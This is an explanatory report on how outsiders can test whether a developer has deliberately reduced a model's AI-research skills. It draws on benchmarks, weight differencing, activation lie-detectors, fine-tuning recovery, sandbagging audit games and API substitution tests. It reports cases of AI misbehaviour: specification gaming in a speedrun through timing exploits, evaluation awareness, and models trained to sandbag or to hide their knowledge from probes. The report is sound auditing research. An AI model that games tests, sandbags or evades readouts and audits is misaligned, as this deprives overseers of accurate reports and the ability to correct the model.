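Outside results on Fable 5.2's AI research skills are mixed. METR found, mainly from the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, that the model is a substantial step above Fable 5.1. METR also relied on an interview and a questionnaire in which Anthropic described the model, and Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before publication, so the finding is partly independent.

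Anthropic named Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.1, as the comparison model, but rated the two about level in AI research. A model well above Fable 5.1 on the speedrun is therefore probably above Opus 5.5 too. This seems to conflict with the claim that Fable 5.2 is level with Opus 5.5 in the reduced areas.

There are at least three ways to reconcile this. The speedrun may lie mostly outside the reduced area, since a model can cut training time by adjusting settings or reorganising the program without writing a kernel or changing the architecture. Anthropic may have applied some of the reduction after METR's September snapshot. Or Opus 5.5 may be better at this task than its overall rating suggests. METR used the same speedrun to evaluate Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), so comparing the models directly on this task would take little new work beyond re-running it on the released version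 of Fable 5.2.

Results on ARI Bench, a benchmark of AI development, suggest the opposite. Breunig cites it because Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3. Yet on general ability, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models and that it is one of the two leaders on Epoch's index. This is the kind of reversal a profile test is meant to detect, and it fits the announced reduction well.

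It would also fit a few other explanations. After BridgeBench, the obvious thing to check is how ARI Bench handles fallbacks and refusals. Requests on some AI development topics still go to the older Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.2, so a benchmark built from such topics might include several fallbacks. Opus 5.5's score in the same setup matters even more. If Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are level on ARI Bench and both trail GLM-5.3, the result supports Anthropic's description. If Fable 5.2 is far below Opus 5.5, something else is wrong, such as a larger reduction than Anthropic announced or a fault in the test.

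Testers can compare later kernel work with results from before the reduction. In July, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) described a kernel by Fable 5 that ran 18.71 times faster than an optimized baseline on a workstation graphics chip, a record on the benchmark KernelBench-Mega. Opus 4.8 had reached 14.4 times, GLM-5.2 11.14 and GPT 5.5 4.34. Fable 5's kernel was about 30% faster than Opus 4.8's. Part of that lead may come from the programming language, because Fable 5 wrote its kernel in CUDA, which gives close control of the chip, while the other models used the higher-level Triton. The figures are also single best entries, so they provide little evidence of how often a model succeeds.

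A tester could give Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 the same kernel problem many times each, always in the same language. If Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5.5 on this and a few hundred other kernel problems, but clearly better on other hard programming tasks, that would be good evidence that the reduction works roughly as Anthropic described.

Testers can also compare a model with the trend over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Fable 5.2 was released ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so at that pace it would complete tasks about 1.5 times as long. But individual releases fall above or below any trend, and this trend covers software tasks in general. The comparison can suggest that progress on kernels has stalled, but it's too coarse to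 measure the size of the shortfall.

### Finding the edge with a ladder of tasks

To find where the reduction starts, a tester can build a ladder of tasks that leads from an area Anthropic called unaffected into one it called reduced, changing one thing at each step. For the engineer who wants faster training code, it might look like this:

| Rung | Task | Status in Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|
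| 1 | Speed up a slow database program | Unaffected (agentic coding) |
| 2 | Speed up data loading for an image classifier | Unaffected (traditional machine learning) |
| 3 | Speed up the classifier's training, using ready-made kernels | Unaffected (traditional machine learning) |
| 4 | Write a new kernel for the classifier | Unclear |
| 5 | Write a new kernel for a language model on an ordinary AI chip | Reduced |

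At each rung, the tester measures Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5. If Anthropic's description is accurate, Fable 5.2 should lead on the first three rungs, provided the tasks are hard enough, and have almost no lead on the fifth. If the lead disappears at rung 4, the reduction applies to kernels whatever they are for. If it disappears only at rung 5, the reduction depends on whether the work is connected with language models. A lead that shrinks as early as rung 2 or 3 would suggest that the reduction spills over into traditional machine learning, as some users suspected in November.

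The tasks on each rung have to be equally hard, or the tester will mistake a change in difficulty for the edge of the reduction. One way to do this is to choose tasks so that Opus 5.5 solves about half of them at every rung, which also leaves room for Fable 5.2 to do better or worse. An unreduced Fable 5.2 still might not have had the same lead over Opus 5.5 on every rung, so it helps to add a few tasks off the main ladder. A kernel for a weather simulation, for example, tests whether the reduction affects kernels unrelated to AI. Architecture work needs its own ladder, perhaps from image models to small language models.

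Comparing the leads on two rungs again means measuring a difference of differences, so detecting a 10-point change takes about 682 tasks per model on each rung. Five rungs would take 3,410 runs of Fable 5.2, or about $90,000 at the per-task cost Artificial Analysis measured. Detecting a 20-point change would take only about a quarter as many runs.

If the edge is sharp, the tester can save money by testing the two ends of the ladder first, then the middle, and repeatedly halving the part that contains the change. On a ladder of nine rungs, this means testing five rungs instead of nine. But training usually affects neighbouring skills to varying degrees, so the lead may fade over several rungs. In that case no single rung marks the edge, and an accurate report lists the estimated lead and margin of error for each rung.

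### Other causes of a misleading gap

The test setup can hide a difference or create one. In the image-classifier contest in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a task close to rung 3, Fable 5 started with the fastest known program. Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT 5.5 could improve that program, so the testers gave them an older, slower one. By the test's own timing, the three models improved their different starting programs by similar amounts: 22.0% for Fable 5, 22.9% for Opus 4.8 and 23.4% for GPT 5.5. Fable 5's figure fell to 7.6% once the testers removed changes that exploited how they measured time, such as a 60-second pause to let the chip cool before the clock started and repeated submissions of the same program in the hope of landing on a faster machine. For kernel tests in particular, testers have to use the same machine throughout and rerun every winning program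 under identical conditions.

Differences in how readily models exploit a test also affect comparisons between them. When Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 5, it examined 18 suspicious transcripts. Mowshowitz reports that in 16 of them, the model had found a way to score more points but didn't use it because that would have been cheating. This would have made Opus 5 look weaker than it was when compared with a model that cheated more readily.

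Effort settings and time limits matter for similar reasons. *How good is Mythos?* notes that performance on a simulated cyberattack varies considerably with the budget for the test, and that the UK institute therefore plots its results against the number of tokens used. The same number of tokens costs much less on some models than on others. More effort doesn't always help. Some users found that Opus 5 did better at lower effort, partly because at higher effort it spends time on unproductive checks of its own work. A tester who runs both models at several settings can see whether a gap between them persists across settings or appears at only one.

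Leaked test items are hard to avoid because people in this field publish their best solutions. In the classifier contest, Fable 5 had memorised the entire fastest known program, while Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had memorised the older one. Fable 5's record kernel from July could also end up in a later model's training data, and that model might then reproduce it from memory even if it had lost the ability to invent it. New, private tasks avoid this problem. Anthropic keeps traffic to Fable 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days but says it doesn't train new Claude models on it, so a tester who trusts that statement should be able to keep using a private test.

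Some models also change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's behavioural audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audits didn't test kernel skill, but if awareness raises or lowers effort, two models that notice tests at different rates could show a performance gap unrelated to any reduction.

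Terms of service can also hinder testing. A provider may restrict automated querying, attempts to work out how a model functions, or the publication of comparisons, and a tester who breaks the rules may lose access partway through. Anthropic's terms forbid building a competing model. Measuring Claude's kernels doesn't amount to that, but thousands of similar requests for language-model training code could look to the company like an attempt to build one. A large enough test could also look like distillation and trigger the fallback, which would ruin the test. Asking for permission solves this, but it tells the company which account is running the test.

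### What a clean result licenses

Suppose a tester avoids all of these problems, runs 1,372 kernel tasks on each of two models, and finds that both solve 70%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.42 / 1,372) ≈ 3.4 points

so the tester can say that any gap between the models on tasks like these is probably no larger than about 3.4 points. With 353 tasks each, the margin would be 6.8 points.

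That bounds only the gap between the two models. The reduction could be much larger, since Fable 5.2 could have lost a 20-point lead on kernels and still match Opus 5.5. A profile test comes closer to measuring the reduction because it estimates the lost lead, but its estimate depends on the comparison models. If their developers had held back the same skill, perhaps because they had the same fears, the line fitted to their scores would be too low and the suspect model would look normal.

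The bound also covers only the areas, settings and model version tested. A test that finds no reduction on kernels doesn't rule one out in architecture work, and no number of such tests can prove that a model has no reduction anywhere. But a team that needs a model for one kind of work doesn't need that proof. It can compare models on a few hundred tasks from its own projects to find out whether another model would do the job better.

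## What more can be learned with access to the weights?

If the engineer with the slow kernel could download Claude Fable 5.2, they would have a very long list of numbers and no record of what Anthropic had done to them. Each skill is spread across many of these numbers, so the engineer couldn't tell whether the model's skill at writing kernels had been reduced just by reading them. But they could do experiments that a developer's servers don't allow, such as running the model without filters or fallbacks, recording its activations, training it further, or comparing its weights with another version's. Researchers have done all of this with smaller open models, though they usually made the reductions themselves and so knew what the tests should find.

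### Subtracting one version from another

The most direct experiment needs the weights from before the reduction as well as after. If W is one grid of weights in the original and W′ is the same grid in the released model, then ΔW = W′ − W gives every change. It doesn't show what the changes do. But a layer turns incoming activations x into Wx, so the edit changes the layer's output by ΔWx, and the size of that change is

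‖ΔWx‖² = xᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW)x

A tester can therefore feed in the activations for different words and see which ones the edit affects most. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in TRACER, a method for identifying concepts that publishers have removed from image and video generators without naming them. TRACER searches a large vocabulary for the word that best accounts for the change in the weights. It then finds the word that best accounts for the remaining change, and repeats this until the leading word no longer stands out from the rest. This produces a list of the removed concepts and a count. TRACER takes seconds and requires neither images nor knowledge of the unlearning method the publisher used.

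This shows whether a reduction exists and where its edges are about as well as could be hoped, but under favourable conditions. The tester has the original weights, the vocabulary contains the removed concepts, and unlearning is the only difference between the two versions. A commercial language model gets a lot of other training before release, and subtraction would mix the effects of that training with those of unlearning. "Church" is also a much easier target than kernel optimization, which involves long stretches of code and has no single word for it.

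Some of the same evidence exists for language models. *TRACE* (2026) partly reconstructs the text that a model was supposed to forget, using snapshots of the model from before and after the unlearning. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) examined 258 unlearned models and picked out forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. Munis, Sabato and colleagues (2026) used a model's attention patterns to sort texts into retained, forgotten and never seen, and scored about 0.32 to 0.35, while guessing would score roughly a third.

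Even the complete removal of a training example can go undetected. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models, retraining from scratch with single examples left out so that they knew the removal was complete. Their test still missed many of the removals. In one experiment, it detected 7.8% of the removals only when it drew on more of the model's activations than the final layer uses, and it never detected some others.

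Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on tests of this kind. Suppose a tester wants a separate score for each of n possible removals. Each score has to respond strongly to its own removal and at most ρ times as strongly to any other. If the scores are weighted sums of d measurements, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For 1,000 possible removals and ρ = 0.1, the tester needs at least 91 measurements. Leaving out one training example is a far smaller change than weakening a whole subject, so this minimum is weak evidence about whether testers would miss a large reduction. It is more relevant to finding a reduction's edges, because distinguishing many small areas from one another takes many independent measurements.

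### A lie detector for multiple-choice questions

The lie-detector test that Dingeto published in September 2026 uses a model's activations to find which multiple-choice option the model recognises as correct, whatever answer it gives. The test adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner reads a suspect several possible details of a crime, only one of them true, and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one.

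The readout works in three steps:

1. For each option j, record x_j, the activations at one middle layer when the model reaches the option's last token.
2. Take questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each one, subtract the average activations of the wrong options from those of the right option. The average of these differences is a direction, w.
3. On a new question, score each option by r_j = x_j · w. The option with the highest score is the recognised answer.

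Ten known questions are enough to find a usable w. The model itself appears to use this direction. When Dingeto added w to the activations of a wrong option, the model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion weights. To make a model that conceals knowledge, Dingeto trained a low-rank add-on so that Gemma answered correctly when a trigger appeared in the prompt and wrongly when it didn't. The correct answers showed that the model still had the knowledge. A variant learned to imitate a weaker model instead of just answering wrongly. Dingeto also tested two Gemma models altered by other researchers, one that needed a password to perform well and one with circuit breaking. For comparison, he made a model unlearn hazardous knowledge with RMU, the method that pushes activations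 for an unwanted subject towards a meaningless point.

The table gives the share of questions on which the readout found the right answer. The last column gives this share for questions whose answers the model never learned. Guessing would score 0.25.

| Gemma 2 model | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
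| Password-locked, made by others | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken, made by others | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |

All five models gave wrong answers in their outputs, but the readout found the right answer most of the time when the model was concealing it. After unlearning, it found the right answer hardly more often than it did for unknown questions. The 95% interval for the unlearned model, 0.30 to 0.49, overlaps the interval for unknown questions.

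The readout may also help show how far a reduction spreads beyond its target. When Dingeto applied unlearning only to cybersecurity, recognition in that subject fell to 0.34, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. He correctly describes those two subjects as still readable, but the losses are large for subjects that weren't targeted. A tester who had the earlier version of the model could map this spillover subject by subject.

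### What a high or low reading means

If the right answer can be read from a model's activations on question after question, but the model keeps giving a wrong one, the knowledge is still in the weights. This is good evidence of suppression.

A low reading is harder to interpret because it has at least three possible causes. The developer may have erased the knowledge, scrambled the activations in a way that further training can undo, or never taught the model the subject. RMU seems mostly to scramble activations, since ordinary further training brings much of the knowledge back. The readout also can't distinguish a built-in reduction from ordinary ignorance, which is the distinction the engineer most wants to make.

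Readouts can also overstate how much a model has kept after unlearning. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class of picture, such as aeroplanes. A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) could still pick out the forgotten class, but this didn't prove that the model had kept it. A probe worked about as well on a model that had never trained on that class, because features learned from other pictures were enough to tell it apart. Any similar test needs a baseline to guard against this mistake, such as Dingeto's unknown questions.

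The readout also needs a list of candidate answers. Dingeto extended it to trivia questions without options by using the model's own sampled answers as candidates, but the readout still doesn't cover open-ended reasoning. A tester could show a model four kernels and ask which runs fastest, though recognising a fast kernel is a different skill from writing one. The clean result for unlearning in a single subject comes from only one RMU run on one model.

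Training can also defeat this test. Dingeto trained a model to keep its recognition from showing in the readout while still answering well when the trigger appeared, and its readings fell to the level measured for unknown questions. A developer could presumably use the same method to make a suppressed capability look erased.

To flag concealment on a question whose answer the tester doesn't know, Dingeto compares the recognised answer with the one the model gave:

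D = r_recognised − r_given

A large D suggests that the model is concealing something. This version of the test takes the direction w from an earlier checkpoint of the model, which outsiders often lack. In the model trained to answer wrongly, D was higher for a question whose answer the model was concealing than for one whose answer it didn't know 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is weak evidence for a single question, but a tester can pool results from hundreds of questions.

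Users can see some of this evidence without the weights if the provider shows token probabilities. Suppose a model always answers B, which is wrong, but gives B a probability of 0.40 and the right answer, C, 0.38. A long run of such near misses, unlike a single one, suggests that the model knows more than its answers show. Measures based only on outputs ranked concealed questions above unknown ones 85% of the time for the password-locked model and 86% for the circuit-broken one, about as often as measures based on activations did. Both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. The activations helped more when a model was confidently wrong.

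### Traces that unlearning leaves

Unlearning can also be detectable on prompts unrelated to the removed subject. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell an unlearned model from its original, and they report over 90% accuracy even on such prompts.

Chen and colleagues used two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from its original answers. They gave the original and unlearned versions the same questions, some on hazardous subjects and some on general knowledge. They then trained the classifier on either the written answers or the activations just before the model computes its token probabilities. The activations gave the clearer signal. For RMU, some of the differences between versions appeared in the middle layers and were hard to see in the final one.

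Text alone was enough to detect unlearning in some models but not in others. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists detection accuracy on general-knowledge questions after RMU as 96% for Yi-34B, 79% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 77% for Qwen2.5-14B and 54% for Zephyr-7B, where guessing would get 50%. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Unlearning was easiest to detect in the largest model, although accuracy didn't rise strictly with size. The classifier's training examples also mattered. According to Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a classifier trained only on answers about hazardous subjects did little better than chance on unrelated ones.

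Even at these rates, most of the models a classifier flags could be false positives if unlearning is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models have undergone unlearning, and a classifier is right about 90% of the unlearned models and 90% of the others. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 unlearned models and 9.5 of the other 95, so only about a third of the flagged models will be unlearned. A tester can improve on this by combining the classifier's results on many answers from each model, provided its mistakes don't all have the same cause.

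They might well have the same cause. The classifier learned to tell an original model from an unlearned version of it, and a company's released model differs from its earlier versions in many ways unrelated to unlearning. To use the method on a commercial model, a tester would also need examples of that model, or a closely related one, with and without unlearning. Filtering the pretraining data or leaving out some exercises would leave no such trace, because neither involves unlearning.

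### Training the model to see what comes back

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, is a stronger test because a suppressed skill should come back quickly. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models without releasing the weights.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with clever prompting in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion weights. They saved eight versions per method during training and added one other researchers had published, for 65 models in all. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's activations or weights.

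The table gives scores for some of the methods on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of near-hazardous knowledge. Each score is for the best version of the method.

| Method | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best attack on the model itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
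| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

A tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all of the knowledge, but fine-tuning showed that most of it could easily be recovered. The fine-tuning runs used at most 16 updates and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. The one method that resisted fine-tuning, tamper attack resistance, had badly damaged the model, lowering its conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12.

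Little of the recovery can come from the model learning new biology from the papers used in fine-tuning, because so few examples contain little to learn, and attacks of the same kind raised the original model's score by only one point. The recovered score is therefore a reasonable lower bound on what the model had kept. For RMU, the unlearning had hidden at least 57 − 26 = 31 points of ability.

Attacks on the model also help to predict what future prompts might reveal. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the models when compared with private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen. Che and colleagues point out that these results all come from a single original model, but *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also found that minimal fine-tuning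 easily restores behaviour a model appeared to have forgotten.

A quick recovery therefore shows that a skill was suppressed, but a slow one doesn't rule out that someone reduced it. If Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's kernel skills by leaving out practice, fine-tuning on kernels would supply that practice, and the model would improve much as any model does when it is taught something new.

### The sandbagging game

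In the experiments so far, researchers knew which models had a reduction and tested whether a method could detect it. Auditors have a harder job because they don't know which models have one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) simulated that job in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, working at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging here means that a model deliberately performs below its ability.

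One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and three were benign. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. It knew nothing about how the first team had trained the models, but it could compare them with Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model it knew to be honest. It had 160 person-hours without training access, then another 80 with it.

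The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' belief that it was sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks, imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
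| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the honest weak model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

At the end of the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The first team had trained it to match the weaker model's full token probabilities as well as its answers, so its mistakes looked genuine, and no prompt the auditors tried exposed it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 this way, but a model that imitated Opus 5.5 on kernels would fit the description of Fable 5.2 as performing "at about the level of Opus 5.5".

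Expectations can badly mislead a tester, as happened with Yew, which was the auditors' own honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a bigger model to do better. When it didn't, they took ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had just failed, as signs of sandbagging. Some users made similar judgements about Claude in November 2026, with far less data.

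Reading activations helped less than it might have. Probes trained to detect dishonesty gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but they also fired on harmless double negatives, so the auditors didn't rely on them.

Fine-tuning was the most useful method. The auditors trained a model on one correct demonstration of a task and measured how much its score rose, which exposed Cedar's capability reduction. They ran out of time to try this on Yew or on Oak's hacking exercises. A later test on those exercises found a gain of about 35 points. Fine-tuning also raised some scores that had not been reduced. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, which kept it under suspicion.

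Oak's result also shows that testers can overestimate how much ability a model is hiding. Its password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain was unrelated to the sandbagging. A tester who attributed the whole gain to sandbagging would have overestimated the hidden ability nearly threefold.

The game's rules barred the first team from using a benign model that had lost more than five points on any task in the game. Taylor and colleagues explain that they needed this rule because no one had a reliable way to verify that a model had lost a capability. Without one, they couldn't tell a model that had lost a capability from one that was hiding it, even though they had trained the model themselves.

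The game is a limited guide to real audits. The two sandbaggers came from the same original model, there was only one team of auditors, and the rules barred the auditors from working out which public models the five had come from. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate general detection rates from the game.

### Why the theoretical limit does not apply

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a model can plant some hidden behaviours that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Because the proof covers only some hidden behaviours, it does not show that every built-in capability reduction is undetectable.

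The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because it requires the inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour to be extremely rare in ordinary use. If they were common, a simple accuracy test would distinguish the altered model from a normal one. A reduction in kernel skill affects kernel requests in general, and a tester can write as many of those as the budget allows. The strongest version of the result, which holds even against a tester with the full weights, covers only some simple kinds of model, not large language models.

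A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), narrows the result further. It shows that if a hidden trigger enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, someone with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule behind the trigger. This finding is about working out a trigger from examples of it, not discovering that one exists.

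The simpler problem with ordinary reductions is that testers can find plenty of failures but have no unreduced version of the model for comparison.

### What each level of access can show

Users of closed models such as Claude have the first level of access in the table below, and the second if the provider shows token probabilities. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, usually for selected models and with limits on the training data. Anyone can have the fourth level of access to a model with published weights, but normally only the developer and any auditors it admits have the fifth.

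| Access | Does a reduction exist? | Where are its edges? | How large is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Can show an unexpected weakness, but not its cause | Roughly, with many matched tasks | Only the gap to some other model |
| Outputs and token probabilities | Can also show near misses that suggest hidden knowledge, unless the model imitates a weaker one | As above, with somewhat more information from each question | As above, with hints of hidden knowledge |
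| Fine-tuning | Fast recovery reveals suppression; slow recovery settles nothing | By comparing how fast different skills recover | An estimate of the suppressed part, which new learning can inflate |
| Weights | Readouts can reveal hidden knowledge, and unlearning may leave traces | By subject, with readouts; more precisely if an earlier version is available | As for fine-tuning, or the gap to an earlier version |
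| Weights and training records | Yes, if the records are complete and honest | Intended edges from the records, actual edges by testing saved versions | The gap between versions with and without the change |

Even complete records can leave the size of a capability reduction unknown. If the developer reduced a skill by leaving out training exercises, no saved version of the model ever had the skill. To measure the reduction, the developer would have to train a second model with the exercises included.

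## How can a developer's statement about a reduction be checked?

When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, it made five claims about the reduction. Any customer can check some of them, but checking others requires a version of the model or access to servers that only Anthropic has.

| What Anthropic claimed | Who could check it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| It limited some research skills during training | An auditor Anthropic admits | Training records, or versions with and without the change |
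| The limited areas include kernels and language-model architectures | Customers roughly, an auditor more precisely | Many matched tasks on several models |
| Skill in those areas is about level with Opus 5.5 | Any customer | The same tasks on both models |
| Coding, hardware and traditional AI research are unaffected | An auditor | Scores in each field with and without the change |
| Anthropic doesn't alter these skills while serving the model | Customers in part; fully, only someone who can verify what the servers run | Repeated comparisons of outputs, or proof from the hardware |

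Anthropic gave a level of skill instead of the size of the reduction. Customers would have learned more from the size, but they couldn't have checked it without an unreduced model for comparison.

Even the claim that a reduction exists could be false. A company whose model turned out to be poor at kernels might find it convenient to say it had limited that ability deliberately, as a precaution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but customers' tests would give the same results either way.

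### Comparing a service with the original model

Customers can do more to check the claim about serving, because researchers have developed tests for a similar problem. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, and a seller can save money by secretly running a smaller model or a quantized version, which has rounded weights that take up less memory.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two distributions. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so one answer shows little, but the pattern over many answers is characteristic. In their standard test, they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of each. They collected about ten answers per passage from the reference weights and ten from the service, then calculated the distance between the two sets with the maximum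 mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference model, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got good results by counting the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the service runs the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the three terms cancel out.

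A one-word answer makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference model picks red 80% of the time and blue 20%, while the service picks each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and one from each source also match with probability 0.5. So

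MMD² = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18

Chance alone also produces some distance between two small samples. To find out how much, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups, compute the distance between the groups, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the one between the original samples, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

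In simulations, this test caught a typical case of quantization or watermarking 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it, with a stricter threshold of 1%, to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that customers send requests to) from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Some services were further from the published weights than a completely different model would have been. But a different distribution isn't necessarily worse, and the distance was only moderately correlated with the gap in accuracy on a coding test.

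They also fine-tuned a Llama model on code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. A company that swapped in weights with a further reduction would therefore risk detection on prompts unrelated to the reduced skill.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

A dishonest service can make the test much weaker by substituting the model only some of the time. If it sends a share s of requests to another model, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of s²:

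MMD²(mixed) = s² × MMD²(full substitution)

When a service substitutes 20% of requests, only 4% of the squared distance remains. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that at this share the test detected a quantized model about as often as it raised false alarms. For some smaller models, it caught quantization less than 20% of the time even when the service substituted every request. They also trained classifiers to tell a quantized model's text from the original's, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name was unreliable because a hidden instruction often made models from other families claim to be Llama.

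The hidden June limit on Fable 5 was a selective change of this kind. If it affected 0.03% of requests, the squared distance on ordinary prompts would have been about a ten-millionth of its full size, so no practical number of Wikipedia passages would have detected it. On requests for pretraining pipelines, the affected share might have been close to 100%. This test therefore needs targeted prompts too, but the provider can still defeat it by recognising those prompts and sending them to the genuine model, while sending everything else to the substitute.

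Newer tests are much cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for relays, which resell access to other companies' models. The test involves repeatedly asking a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models have distinctive favourites. It could detect most substitutions among 16 models with five such questions and 250 requests, for an estimated $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to the tools a model chooses when it works as an agent.

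Cheap tests are also easy to misread. Miao and colleagues found that an endpoint running the right model can fail a test because of a small change in settings. They state that they test the behaviour of a service, including any hidden instructions or search tools, and not the model's weights.

*DiFR* (2025) removes some of the randomness by having the service and a trusted copy of the model use the same sampling seed, the number that determines the "random" choice of tokens. The verifier can then compare individual answers instead of whole distributions. This requires both the trusted copy and the provider's cooperation.

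### Closed models have no public original

All these comparisons need a reference. For Llama, it is the set of weights that Meta published, and for a relay that resells Claude, it is Anthropic's own service. But someone testing Anthropic's own service has no reference, because the only copy of Fable 5.2 that customers can reach is the one under test.

Gao and colleagues suggest using a service's own earlier answers as the reference. This comparison can show that the service has changed since the first sample, but not that it differs from the original model. A hidden limit active on launch day would be part of the baseline, so the test would find a change only when the company removed the limit.

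Watching for changes has become very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the researchers sent the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Checking one endpoint this way for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. They asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

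This method detected changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it worked less well on changes made with low-rank add-on weights, one of the methods Anthropic had named for its June limit. In a small Qwen model, one step of low-rank training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. The method also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace provided. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic did not provide them in March 2025.

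Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without using the probabilities. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest temperature setting, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The method failed at two other endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the testers couldn't see the first token it produced.

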